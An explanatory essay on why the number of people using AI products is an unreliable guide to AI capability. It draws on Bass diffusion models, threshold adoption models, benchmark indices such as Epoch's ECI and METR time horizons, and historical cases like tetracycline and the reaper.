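# Telling the spread of AI products apart from the growth of AI capability

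## What is the difference between what AI can do and how widely it is used?

An AI system's capability is what it can do when tested, whether or not anyone outside its developer uses it. Uptake means people and firms starting to use a product and using it more. Uptake is an unreliable guide to capability, though a tempting one because user numbers are easier to understand than test scores. Rising uptake can reflect greater capability, since better products tend to win users. But a product can also win users because it is cheap or built into an app they already have, with no change in what the underlying model can do.

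On 6 February 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba opened a 3 billion yuan ($430 million) holiday campaign by handing out 25-yuan vouchers for free drinks through its chatbot app, Qwen. The rush of downloads overwhelmed the app's systems, according to Caixin's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026). More than 73.5 million people used Qwen the next day, according to a count by the research firm QuestMobile that Michigan Public (2026) reported. Somebody who saw only that number could not tell whether people were using Qwen because Alibaba's model had become much better or because the company was giving away drinks.

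The free tea is fairly clearly a better explanation for this surge than an improvement in the model. Daily use fell back after the holiday, and one delivery driver whom Michigan Public followed took the free drink and returned to an app he already knew. The research organisation Epoch AI's table of models' test scores lists no new Qwen release between 24 September 2025 and 16 February 2026. The table is not exhaustive and may omit a smaller update, but the surge seems to have come between releases. Most cases are harder to judge because a new model, a price cut and a publicity campaign tend to arrive together.

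### One model, from training to routine use

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It was one of the first reasoning or "thinking" models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. Until then, the highest score on Epoch AI's list was 130.0, on a scale explained below. o1-preview scored 135.8, and o1-mini, a smaller model released the same day, scored 136.6. The frontier is the highest capability that any system has reached by a given date, and capability growth is how fast the frontier rises.

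Strictly, the frontier had moved before that September day, because OpenAI had the model as soon as its training ended. The time between the end of a model's training and its release to users is its release lag. Outsiders seldom know how long this lag is, and a chart that dates models by release places every rise in the frontier somewhat late.

An adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming available and a given group using it, so one product has many adoption lags. Enthusiasts tried o1-preview at once. Almost a year later, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using thinking models on any given day, according to the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 329 days after o1-preview, with an automatic switcher that chose the kind of model for the user. Use of thinking models then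 rose sharply. The ordinary ChatGPT user therefore had an adoption lag of at least about eleven months, and a change in product design did much to end it.

Trying a product is very different from using it routinely. The adoption share is the fraction of possible users who use a product at all. Intensity of use is how much each user does with it, measured in hours, tasks or spending. One can rise while the other falls. For example, in an imaginary office of 100 people, ten use a chatbot for an hour a day in March, and forty use it for five minutes a day in June. The adoption share has quadrupled, but total use has dropped from ten hours a day to three hours and twenty minutes.

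Real figures show a similar gap. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, discusses a survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Most used it infrequently, and their use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. The survey also found that AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which reached 20% of adults in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this comparison ignores hours of use and the difference in price, since a PC was expensive and a chatbot costs little or nothing to try. They think it quite possible that AI has spread more slowly than the PC did when measured by intensity of use.

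### Three stages and their speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process by which AI moves from research to everyday use into three stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, that improve what AI can do. Innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Diffusion is the social process through which a technology spreads as people and firms decide to adopt it. In a slide talk that shares the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan splits diffusion in two and gives an example and a measure for each stage.

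| Stage | Example | Yardstick | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Uplift studies (how much the product helps people at work) | Models that can do a task, but not reliably |
| Diffusion: early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves |
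| Diffusion: adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The speeds differ because each stage depends on something different, so a method can be sound while the product is still far off. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess within hours by playing against itself, since losing a game does no harm. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop of driving, collecting data and improving, but it took them over two decades because every round had to be safe enough for real roads.

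Good results in testing do not guarantee a working product. The health-software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which could not help a doctor who had not yet noticed the condition. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that "deployment is not diffusion", because a company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but those people still have to learn what it is good for and rearrange their work around it.

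Some people doubt that diffusion, the last stage, must stay slow even when invention speeds up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner for the view that a sufficiently capable system could adapt itself to each organisation, learn on the job and remove obstacles to its own deployment. Faster invention would then lead to faster diffusion. If that happens, uptake will become better evidence of capability than it is now. It would still be worth recording the stages separately, because otherwise nobody could tell that faster invention had sped up diffusion.

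### Measuring capability without counting users

To compare the two curves, one needs a measure of capability with no user numbers in it. Two such measures recur in what follows.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses 41 benchmarks to rate models on a single scale. Old and new models are hard to compare because they have often taken different tests, and a test that was hard in 2023 may now be so easy that every new model passes. Epoch AI uses the results of models that have taken several of the same tests to work out which tests are harder. A chain of these overlaps links the oldest tests to the newest. Models score higher for doing well on harder tests.

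Epoch AI explains that the index's scale is arbitrary. It set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. A ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and a steeper line means faster progress. The index also shares the faults of its benchmarks. Developers can inflate a model's score by training it towards particular tests, and a model that excels in one specialty can score low overall.

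The other measure, the time horizon from the evaluation organisation METR, expresses capability in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on software and research tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI agents. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds, converting data from one format to another by working out the rules from examples takes 56 minutes, and rewriting a trading simulator to run about thirty times faster takes eight hours. AI agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a 50% success rate.

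A simple curve of this kind is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the time horizon, and b is how sharply success falls off. Suppose h is two hours and b is 1 (invented numbers). The agent then succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Somebody who needs 80% reliability would therefore think of this agent as a half-hour agent. Kwa and colleagues found a gap of about that size in their own data, where 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% ones.

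METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for the length of time an AI can work unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person. The human in the comparison is also someone like a new hire, who knows the trade but not the project. Nearly all the tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and all are tidier than most paid work. The estimates are also imprecise. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Errors of that size often make a comparison between two neighbouring models unreliable, though a long trend across many models can still hold.

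Narayanan and Kapoor's more basic complaint about benchmarks is that the tasks easiest to score are the least like professional work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, but lawyers' work does not consist of answering exam questions. This is a strong reason not to infer economic impact from benchmark scores. It is less of a problem for comparisons over time, provided that what the tests leave out does not change much from year to year.

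### Why people take up a product

Capability is one of at least six causes of how widely people use AI, along with price, distribution, imitation, habit and supply. Most of these affected the use of the Chinese chatbots over just a few weeks.

Price is the most obvious cause of uptake, since Alibaba in effect paid people to open its Qwen app. Distribution, or how easily a product reaches people, favored ByteDance, the market leader. Asia Society put its Doubao chatbot at about 163 million monthly users, helped by its integration into Douyin, the company's video app. Habit works against a new product at first, then helps it if people stay long enough to form one. Often they don't stay that long. KrASIA's *Alibaba's latest Qwen subsidies are a bet on agentic commerce* records that daily users of Qwen, Doubao and Tencent's Yuanbao all declined after the Lunar New Year peak. Supply also limits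 uptake, though people tend to forget it. When Qwen's systems were overloaded, computing capacity limited uptake for a while, and better answers from the model would not have raised it.

Imitation means adopting something because others have, or because everyone is talking about it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to early adopters, who will look at any app with enough buzz, and note that the next 100 million users apparently took about a year.

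Anthropic, which sells AI, treats improvement in the models as a secondary reason for the rapid spread of AI use. Its *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) notes that 40% of US employees reported using AI at work, double the share in 2023. The report attributes this speed to how useful AI already is, the digital infrastructure already in place, and how easily people can use it, by typing or speaking and without training. It adds that rapid improvement "likely reinforces" these factors. These three factors would persist for some time even if the models stopped improving.

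### Two opposite errors

Because a jump in users can have so many causes, its strength as evidence that capability growth has sped up depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the jump is if growth has sped up than if it has not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that your street is wet on nine in ten mornings after a rainy night, and on three in ten after a dry one because street cleaners have been by. A wet street is then three times as probable if it rained, so it is modest evidence of rain. If the cleaners start coming every morning, the street is always wet, the ratio falls to one, and a wet street is no longer evidence of rain. Alibaba's vouchers had a similar effect, because they would have drawn in users whether or not capability growth had sped up.

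One error is to read fast uptake as fast capability growth. Qwen's record day is an example, and Narayanan and Kapoor mention two from outside AI, Pokémon Go and Threads, which grew at least as quickly as ChatGPT in their first weeks. Nobody took either as a sign of a sudden advance in computing, and Threads, which could draw on Instagram's existing users, later proved something of a disappointment.

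The opposite error is to read slow uptake as stalled capability. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 147.5 in June 2025, a gain of nearly eleven points. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so this gain was about two doublings. Reasoning models were responsible for it, but most ChatGPT users had not used them by mid-2025, and anyone who judged the models by their share of users would have concluded that little was happening. The gap between what AI systems can do and what people use them for is called a capability overhang, and it was large during those months.

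Both the reviews of GPT-5 and the usage figures after its release could have misled people about AI capability. Many people found the model disappointing, and readers of the reviews announced a plateau. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a surge of interest in their essay, apparently from readers who now expected AI to slow down. They thought this strange, since their argument for gradual change had never depended on capability stalling. The use of thinking models jumped in the same days, which a reader of usage charts could have mistaken for a breakthrough. Measured capability had stayed on trend: GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the ECI, and the trend line that Epoch AI later fitted to the leading reasoning models passes through 150.1 on that date.

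## Can uptake speed up while the product stays the same?

Uptake can speed up for years while the product stays the same, because people copy each other, and the more people have a product, the more there are to copy. The standard mathematics for this comes from the study of epidemics, with people "catching" a product from those who already have it. Woo and Magee (2017) explain in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* that epidemic models assume that all consumers have the same taste and that the product does not change. Any acceleration in such a model must therefore come from something other than improvement.

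Let F be the share of a product's eventual adopters who have already adopted it. The simplest epidemic model is

dF/dt = qF(1 − F)

where q is how readily people catch the product from one another. Growth is slow at first because few people have the product to pass on, and slow at the end because few people remain to catch it. In between it is fast, which gives the familiar S-curve. The model has one obvious flaw: if F starts at zero it stays there, since nobody can catch a product that nobody has.

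The marketing scholar Frank Bass added the missing first adopters to the model in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). He tested it on sales of eleven consumer durables, and it predicted the size and timing of their sales peaks well. According to Muller and Peres in *Innovation Diffusion*, researchers largely ignored the paper until two critics attacked it in 1972. By 2022 it had over 10,000 citations.

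### The Bass model

Bass's equation adds one term:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The first bracket is the rate at which people who have yet to adopt do so, and the second is the share of people who have yet to adopt. The rate has a constant part, p, for people who adopt on their own or because of advertising, and a part, qF, that grows with the number of earlier adopters. If p is 0.03 and q is 0.38, the rate is 3% a year at launch. Once half the market has the product, the rate among the rest is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5, or 22% a year.

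Starting from F = 0, the solution is

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

Uptake speeds up as long as the growing pull of imitation outweighs the shrinking pool of people left to persuade. The two balance when F reaches (q − p)/2q, which is always a little under half the market. Putting that value into the solution gives the time of the peak:

t* = ln(q/p)/(p + q)

Sales peak after launch only if q is larger than p. Otherwise they are highest on the first day and then fall. *The Bass Model* (Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn) gives blockbuster films as an example. The model counts only first purchases, so it describes the adoption share but not intensity of use.

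### A product that never changes

Reasonable values for an example are 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 applications from 15 articles. *Research on Innovation* (Hauser, Tellis and Griffin, 2006), drawing on that work and later reviews, puts the average p at about 0.03 and the average q at about 0.4, with q varying a good deal between products. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of marketing course notes, lists published averages of 0.38 to 0.53 for q and 0.0007 to 0.03 for p, which puts 0.03 at the top of the range for p.

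The table shows the model's results for these values, not data from a real product. The last column shows what the total would have been if growth had stayed exponential.

| Year | New adopters that year (% of market) | Total adopters (%) | Total if growth stayed exponential (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| 4 | 8.3 | 23.3 | 26.2 |
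| 5 | 9.8 | 33.1 | 40.8 |
| 6 | 10.8 | 43.9 | 61.4 |
| 7 | 11.0 | 54.9 | 90.8 |
| 8 | 10.3 | 65.2 | 132.4 |

Yearly new adopters triple between the first year and the seventh, and the formula puts the peak at 6.2 years, although the product never changes. Somebody who saw only these sales figures might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the product had improved.

The early years also look exponential. While F is small, the equation is close to dF/dt = p + (q − p)F, so new adoptions grow at a continuous rate of q − p, here 35% a year, and double about every two years. After three years the true curve and the exponential one are less than a percentage point apart. By year eight the exponential curve has passed 100% of potential adopters. A period of exponential growth in users is therefore weak evidence that anything about the product is changing exponentially.

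A smaller p makes the acceleration look even sharper. In another worked example, with p at 0.001 and q still at 0.38, only 0.1% of the market adopts in the first year and 10% has adopted after ten. Five years later, the total is 44%. An observer could easily mistake this pattern for a product that was poor for a decade and then improved.

Real products often have this kind of quiet start. Hauser and colleagues put the average time from a consumer durable's launch to its takeoff, the sudden spurt in sales, at six years. Muller and Peres caution that the Bass model tends to make this quiet period too short because it assumes that everyone is in contact with everyone else from the beginning. The model shows that a constant product can take off, but it predicts the timing rather poorly.

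### What a good fit leaves open

Bass's q is called the coefficient of imitation, but the equation only requires that people become more likely to adopt as the number of adopters grows. *Innovation diffusion and new product growth models* (Peres, Muller and Mahajan, 2010) lists several reasons why they might. One is word of mouth. Another is status, or wanting to belong to a group whose members have the product. A third is that some products become more useful as more people own them. A fax machine bought in year seven may be the same machine as one bought in year one, but it is more useful to its buyer because it can reach many more people.

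A good fit to the Bass curve does not show that the product stayed the same. Bass and two colleagues later built a generalised model, which multiplies the right-hand side of the equation by a factor for changes in price and advertising. Muller and Peres point out that when these change by a constant percentage each year, the generalised model reduces to the original one. Suppose a product has a p of 0.024 and a q of 0.304, and a steadily falling price speeds up its adoption by a quarter. Its effective values are then 0.03 and 0.38, so its adoption curve is identical to the one in the table, even though the product in the table did not get cheaper every year.

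### Why early figures cannot settle the curve

So far we have assumed that p, q and the size of the market are known. A forecaster has to estimate them from sales, usually long before the peak, and this is much harder than it looks.

One imaginary market has 100 million eventual adopters, with p at 0.03 and q at 0.38. Another has 200 million, with p at 0.015 and q at 0.365. After one year, each product has 3.6 million adopters. After three years, the totals are 15.1 million and 15.5 million, a difference that ordinary errors in sales figures could hide. After ten years, they are 81 million and 127 million.

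This is because the size of the market barely affects early sales. It matters mostly through saturation, which after two years has reduced the rate of adoption in the smaller market by only about 5%. An estimate of the market's size has to come almost entirely from that small slowdown, and random noise can change the rate by as much.

Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, found that the resulting errors tend to run in one direction. The estimated ceiling is often close to the number of people who have adopted by the last date in the data. They followed the estimates for twelve innovations as later observations came in. On average, for each 10% rise in observed penetration, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%, q fell by 10% and p rose by 15%.

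Van den Bulte and Lilien also ran simulations in which the Bass model was exactly right, and the estimates drifted by about as much, so the drift can't be put down simply to the model being wrong for these products. In conditions typical of marketing, the method could underestimate the size of the market by 20% and overestimate q by 30%. When they added free parameters to the model for six innovations, the drift got worse.

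The drift can go in either direction. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* reports opposite patterns depending on which way the diffusion curve is skewed, so a forecaster cannot just correct every early estimate upwards.

These errors can lead analysts to look for an explanation where none is needed. Suppose an analyst estimates a market at 80 million customers when it is really 100 million. When sales pass 80 million, the analyst may be tempted to conclude that the product has improved, but the extra 20 million people were potential customers from the start.

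Lilien and colleagues note that four observations are enough to fit the model by computer, but they recommend taking the market size from another source, such as a survey of long-term purchase intentions. Forecasters can also borrow p and q from similar past products. But the records mostly cover products that succeeded, so the borrowed curve will predict success for nearly any product.

### The antibiotic that doctors seemed to catch from each other

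People can misread the cause of even a complete adoption curve. The classic evidence that innovations spread by contagion is *Medical Innovation*, James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel's study of how doctors in four small Illinois cities adopted the antibiotic tetracycline in the mid-1950s. The researchers had prescription records for 125 doctors and data on which colleagues each doctor talked to about medicine. Doctors appeared to adopt the drug after their colleagues had.

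Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, thought this odd. Tetracycline was closely related to drugs the doctors already used, it had fewer side effects, and a doctor could see within days whether it worked, so doctors had little to ask colleagues about. Its first seller, Lederle, had budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year, about two a week. Lederle's salesmen also visited constantly, and one recalled that "we swamped them with Achromycin", the company's brand name for the drug.

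The original study did not measure this campaign, so Van den Bulte and Lilien counted advertising pages in three medical magazines that many doctors read. They assumed that the effect of each month's advertising faded by 25% a month. They then estimated each doctor's chance of adopting in a given month, using four measures of exposure to colleagues who had already adopted.

Without advertising data, the contagion effect was significant in all four versions of the model, though in one of them only at the loosest usual standard. The odds of adopting were two to three times as high for a doctor with the greatest possible exposure as for a doctor with none. When advertising was included, the contagion effect was not significant in any version, while Lederle's advertising was significant in all of them. A model with advertising but no contagion fitted about as well as the models with both.

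Because the number of adopters and Lederle's accumulated advertising rose together, a model that includes only one of them will attribute the effects of both to it. To illustrate this mistake, Van den Bulte and Lilien quote the sociologist Max Weber's example of people in the street who all put up umbrellas when a shower begins, because they are responding to the rain rather than to each other.

The reanalysis is stronger as a criticism of the old evidence than as proof that doctors ignored their colleagues. Its advertising measure is the same for every doctor and changes only from month to month, so the estimated effect of advertising could include the effect of anything else that rose over those months, including some real contagion. When doctors were asked what had first influenced them, 57% named salesmen and 7% named colleagues. But colleagues were the most common final source of information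 before adoption, at 28%, against 5% for salesmen. This fits a process in which advertising makes doctors aware of a drug and colleagues reassure them about it, and Van den Bulte and Lilien acknowledge that their method could miss a moderate effect of that kind.

Other analysts have since fitted a different kind of model to the same records and found a network effect after all. Burt had earlier found some contagion in *Social Contagion and Innovation* (1987), but concluded that it was not the main cause of the drug's spread. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, a later study of doctors in Manhattan, still found contagion after controlling for salespeople, other marketing and local conditions. So contagion among doctors is probably real, but much smaller than a raw adoption curve suggests.

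Tetracycline was the same compound throughout, so the rise in prescriptions did not show that the drug was getting better. This is true whether doctors were following their colleagues or Lederle's salesmen.

### Can the shape of the curve reveal the cause?

Kandler and Steele (2009) show in *Innovation diffusion in time and space* that the usual adoption curve is consistent both with people learning from each other and with people having different thresholds for adopting. They conclude that telling these explanations apart requires additional information about the context.

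Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, is more hopeful. Young compares three ways adopters affect others. In contagion, people adopt after contact with somebody who has the product. In social influence, they adopt once enough other people have. In social learning, they adopt once other people's results give them enough evidence that the product is worth having. Young argues that each process leaves a characteristic "footprint" in how uptake accelerates, even when people differ widely from one another.

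Contagion is the most restrictive of the three. In the Bass model, the adoption rate among people who have not yet adopted is p + qF. Dividing this by F gives q + p/F, which can only fall as F grows. Differences between people make it fall faster, because the most susceptible adopt first. So the percentage growth in total adopters must decline from the start, and the number of new adopters per year cannot keep rising once half the market has adopted.

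Social influence can break both rules. If 40 people in an office of 100 are each waiting for 55 colleagues to adopt, uptake may rise slowly to 55 and then jump, even though more than half the office has already adopted. Social learning can produce another pattern that contagion cannot, a stall followed by a revival. Evidence about a product keeps accumulating while the number of users stays flat, until there is enough to convince the next group.

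Acceleration is hard to measure because it is a change in a change, and calculating it magnifies any error in the data. Suppose a yearly survey of 1,300 people tracks the product in the table above, and the number of new adopters rises by 1.7% of the market between the third and fourth years. Detecting that rise requires combining three surveys, which gives a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, larger than the rise itself. Reducing the error to a quarter of the rise would take roughly 40,000 respondents every year. A seller's own dated records of first purchases would give a better measure, if the seller were willing to share them.

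Even with perfect counts, an analyst can't tell when half the market has adopted without knowing its eventual size, which early sales predict poorly. The test for late acceleration also can't be run until after that halfway point. Interpreting any of these patterns depends on the product and its marketing staying the same. A jump in uptake after the halfway point might mean that 40 cautious people were waiting for their colleagues, but a price cut or a better version would produce the same jump.

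## When does a better product spread faster?

A better product spreads faster when the improvement makes it worth having for many people who previously had good reason to refuse it. The Bass model doesn't include such people, because it assumes that everyone who hasn't adopted is waiting for an advertisement or someone else's example. In a threshold model, each person adopts once the product's quality for its price passes their personal minimum, so someone who knows all about the product may still be right to turn it down. Improvement then affects adoption directly, but the number of people it brings in depends on how many were already close to their minimum.

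### The farmers who did without a reaper

Obed Hussey patented a horse-drawn reaping machine in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick patented another in 1834, but American farmers did not buy reapers in large numbers until the mid-1850s. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, the traditional explanation is that the Crimean War limited Russian grain exports and drove up the price of wheat. The economic historian Paul David proposed a different explanation in 1966. He later recalled in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* (2003) that the farmers with the most land under grain bought reapers first, and that hearing about the machine was not enough to make those with less buy one.

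A farmer could not buy half a reaper, but the wages it saved depended on the acres it cut. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reaper costs $24 a year to own and saves 40 cents in wages per acre. It breaks even at 60 acres. If wages rise until it saves 60 cents per acre, it breaks even at 40 acres, and every farmer with between 40 and 60 acres now has a reason to buy the same machine. A redesign that raised the saving to 60 cents would have the same effect on sales. In the Midwest, labour became more expensive relative to reapers, McCormick patented a significantly better design in 1845, and the average farm grew. Sales figures alone cannot show how much each of these changes contributed to the reaper's spread.

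Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, found that surprisingly many small farmers were among the early buyers, and that farmers had local markets and cooperative arrangements for sharing reapers. This is stronger evidence against the farm-size version of the model than against the general idea, because three neighbours with 20 acres each can reach a 60-acre threshold together. But when farmers can share, an analyst can't tell who is close to buying from farm sizes alone.

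Thresholds can depend on things other than size. David points out that hybrid corn seed paid off fully only with extra fertiliser, water and weed control, so a farmer who was short of credit could understand the seed perfectly and still refuse it. An earlier survey by David, *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*, reports Davies's 1979 finding that new production methods in British industry spread more slowly where firms typically operated on a small scale and where the investment took longer to pay for itself.

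### From thresholds to an S-curve

In the version that Woo and Magee trace to Davies, users' tastes follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, while the product's performance and price change. A simple form of it needs only a few symbols. The logarithm of the product's capability grows by k a year and the logarithm of its price falls by d a year, so the logarithm of quality for the price, x, rises by k + d. Each user adopts once x reaches a personal threshold. The average threshold is m and the standard deviation, which measures how widely users differ, is s. The product's position relative to its users is then

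z = (x − m)/s

and the adoption share is Φ(z), the fraction of a bell curve that lies below z. Since z rises by (k + d)/s a year, the adoption share grows at

((k + d)/s) × φ(z)

where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The first part is how fast the product moves through the population of users. The height of the curve is how many users it meets on the way.

In an invented example with k + d = 0.5 and s = 1, quality for the price starts two standard deviations below the average threshold and rises by 65% every year.

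| Year | Position (z) | Adoption share (%) | Gain in the year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | 2.3 | – |
| 1 | −1.5 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 30.9 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 19.1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 69.1 | 19.1 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 84.1 | 15.0 |

The product improves at a constant rate, but the yearly gain in adoption more than quadruples in four years and then shrinks. In the first year the product becomes good enough for a few enthusiasts, and by the fourth it is becoming good enough for ordinary users, who are far more numerous.

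Uptake can speed up while improvement slows. If k + d halves after the third year, the share still rises by about nine points in the fourth. That is twice the first year's gain, even though the product was improving twice as fast in the first year.

Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, notes that combining thresholds with learning from neighbours reinforces the S-shape. Real markets probably have both. In their study of machine tools, Karshenas and Stoneman found that larger factories adopted sooner, as a threshold model predicts, and also found strong signs of epidemic learning.

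### Why a small gain can release a rush

The formula contains only the sum of k and d, so we cannot tell from uptake which of them is responsible. A sum of 0.5 could mean that capability is growing by 65% a year at a constant price, or that capability is constant while the price falls by 39% a year. It could also mean that the product is getting slightly worse while its price falls even faster. David likewise treats better performance at an unchanged cost as equivalent to a lower price.

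Price here means everything the user gives up, which is often much more than the seller charges. Hall cites work by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that put the full cost of adopting a networked computer system at about ten times the cost of the hardware. At that ratio, halving the price of the hardware cuts the full cost by only 5%.

How much users differ is also unknown. In David's model, the break-even size falls at a steady rate λ, and farm sizes follow a bell-like distribution whose tightness is γ. Adoption then follows a logistic S-curve with a slope of γ × λ. A slope of 0.5 could therefore come from a break-even size falling by about 10% a year among fairly similar farms (γ = 5), or by about 40% a year among very different ones (γ = 1). David writes that one can't infer anything about how profitable the innovation is from the slope alone. In this simple version, combining the slope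 with one outside measurement, the break-even size when the first farmers bought, is enough to calculate both γ and λ.

Many buyers may also have similar thresholds. Imagine 100 clinics considering a dictation tool, with its quality for the price scored on an invented scale. Ten clinics will adopt it at a score of 20. Another 80 need a score of 60, because only then can they stop paying a typist to check its work. The last ten need 100. As the tool improves from 20 to 59, nearly tripling its score, no more clinics sign up. Then the step from 59 to 60 brings in 80 of them. Someone judging the tool by its sales would conclude that it had stagnated for years and then improved suddenly, when in fact it improved by 39 points while sales were flat and by only one point when they jumped.

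Users also compare a new product with what they already have, which may itself be improving. Hall mentions that sailing ships rapidly became more productive in the nineteenth century as they competed with steam. If sailing ships matched an improvement in steamships, that improvement would have moved few shipowners past their thresholds for switching to steam.

The same advance can spread quickly among one group of users and slowly among another. Few ChatGPT users had taken up reasoning models by mid-2025. *State of AI* (2026) studied traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers send requests to models from many companies, and found that reasoning models went from a negligible share of traffic in early 2025 to more than half by late that year. This measure somewhat overstates their use, since it counts tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, and reasoning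 models use more of them per request. Still, developers, many of whom wanted help with programming, had a use for step-by-step reasoning, while most ChatGPT users evidently had no such use or were unaware of it.

### When a new version replaces an old one

So far the product has improved smoothly, but many products improve in generations. Norton and Bass extended the Bass model to cover them in *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations* (1987). A new generation both attracts new buyers and takes over those of the old one. With two generations, the model gives

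users of the old version = F₁m₁(1 − F₂)

users of the new version = F₂(m₂ + F₁m₁)

Here m₁ is the market for the old version and m₂ is the additional market that only the new one can reach. F₁ and F₂ are how far each version has come along its adoption curve. Suppose m₁ is 100 million, m₂ is 50 million, F₁ is 0.6 and F₂ is 0.3 (invented numbers). The old version then has 42 million users. The seller can truthfully announce 33 million users of the new version, but only 15 million of them come from the market that the improvement opened up. The other 18 million come from the old version's market.

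Even those 18 million are a mix of people who upgraded from the old version and people who skipped it and started with the new one. *A Generalized Norton–Bass Model for Multigeneration Diffusion* separates the two groups, which the original model counts together. Only first purchases raise the adoption share, because people who upgraded had already adopted the product.

A new AI model can draw use away from an older one or increase total use. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) tracked daily use of models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell as use of the new model rose, with no obvious change for rival models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, fully released on 5 February, soon had more use than any of the models Fradkin compared it with, and none of them lost traffic at the same time. Fradkin interprets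 this as a large expansion of the market.

Gemini 2.0 Flash was the less capable of these two new models. It was quick and strong for its price but did not lead the benchmarks, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a frontier model. Ranking the two releases by how much new use they brought in would therefore have put them in the wrong order for capability. Over the same three months, traffic on the platform grew from about 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens a day. Daily spending, which Fradkin calculated at fixed April prices, rose from about $85,000 to over $200,000. Spending per token roughly halved, so much of the growth was probably in cheaper models.

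Companies choose when to release new generations partly for commercial reasons. *Timing, diffusion, and substitution of successive generations of technological innovations* (Mahajan and Muller, 1996) studied IBM's mainframe computers and concluded that a firm should release a new generation either as soon as it is ready or much later, once the previous one has matured. A long quiet period in sales followed by a rush may therefore reflect when the seller chose to release a product rather than when the technology was ready.

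### Buyers who wait for something better

Faster improvement can also slow uptake, because a buyer who expects a much better product next year has a reason to wait. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1976, in a paper reprinted as *On technological expectations* (1983), that economists had neglected this. Refusing to adopt a technology can make sense if it is about to improve, even if the refusal would look irrational were the technology standing still. David concluded that "the promise of faster innovation rates can delay actual adoption decisions", which is awkward for governments.

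Hall writes that the real choice is between adopting now and deferring, and David gives the condition for when to stop deferring. For a machine that lasts indefinitely, a firm should buy once

B ≥ (r + d)P

where B is the yearly benefit of having the machine, P is its price, r is the interest rate and d is the rate at which the price is falling. The right-hand side is what the firm saves by waiting a year: interest on the purchase price, plus the drop in the price itself.

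Suppose the machine costs $1,000, the interest rate is 5%, and one firm would gain $200 a year from it (invented numbers again). If the price is constant, the firm needs to gain only $50 a year to justify buying now, so it buys at once. If the price is falling by 10% a year, the required gain is $150, and the firm still buys at once. If the price is falling by 30% a year, the required gain is $350. The firm would make money by buying today, but it makes more by waiting almost two years, until the price has dropped to about $571.

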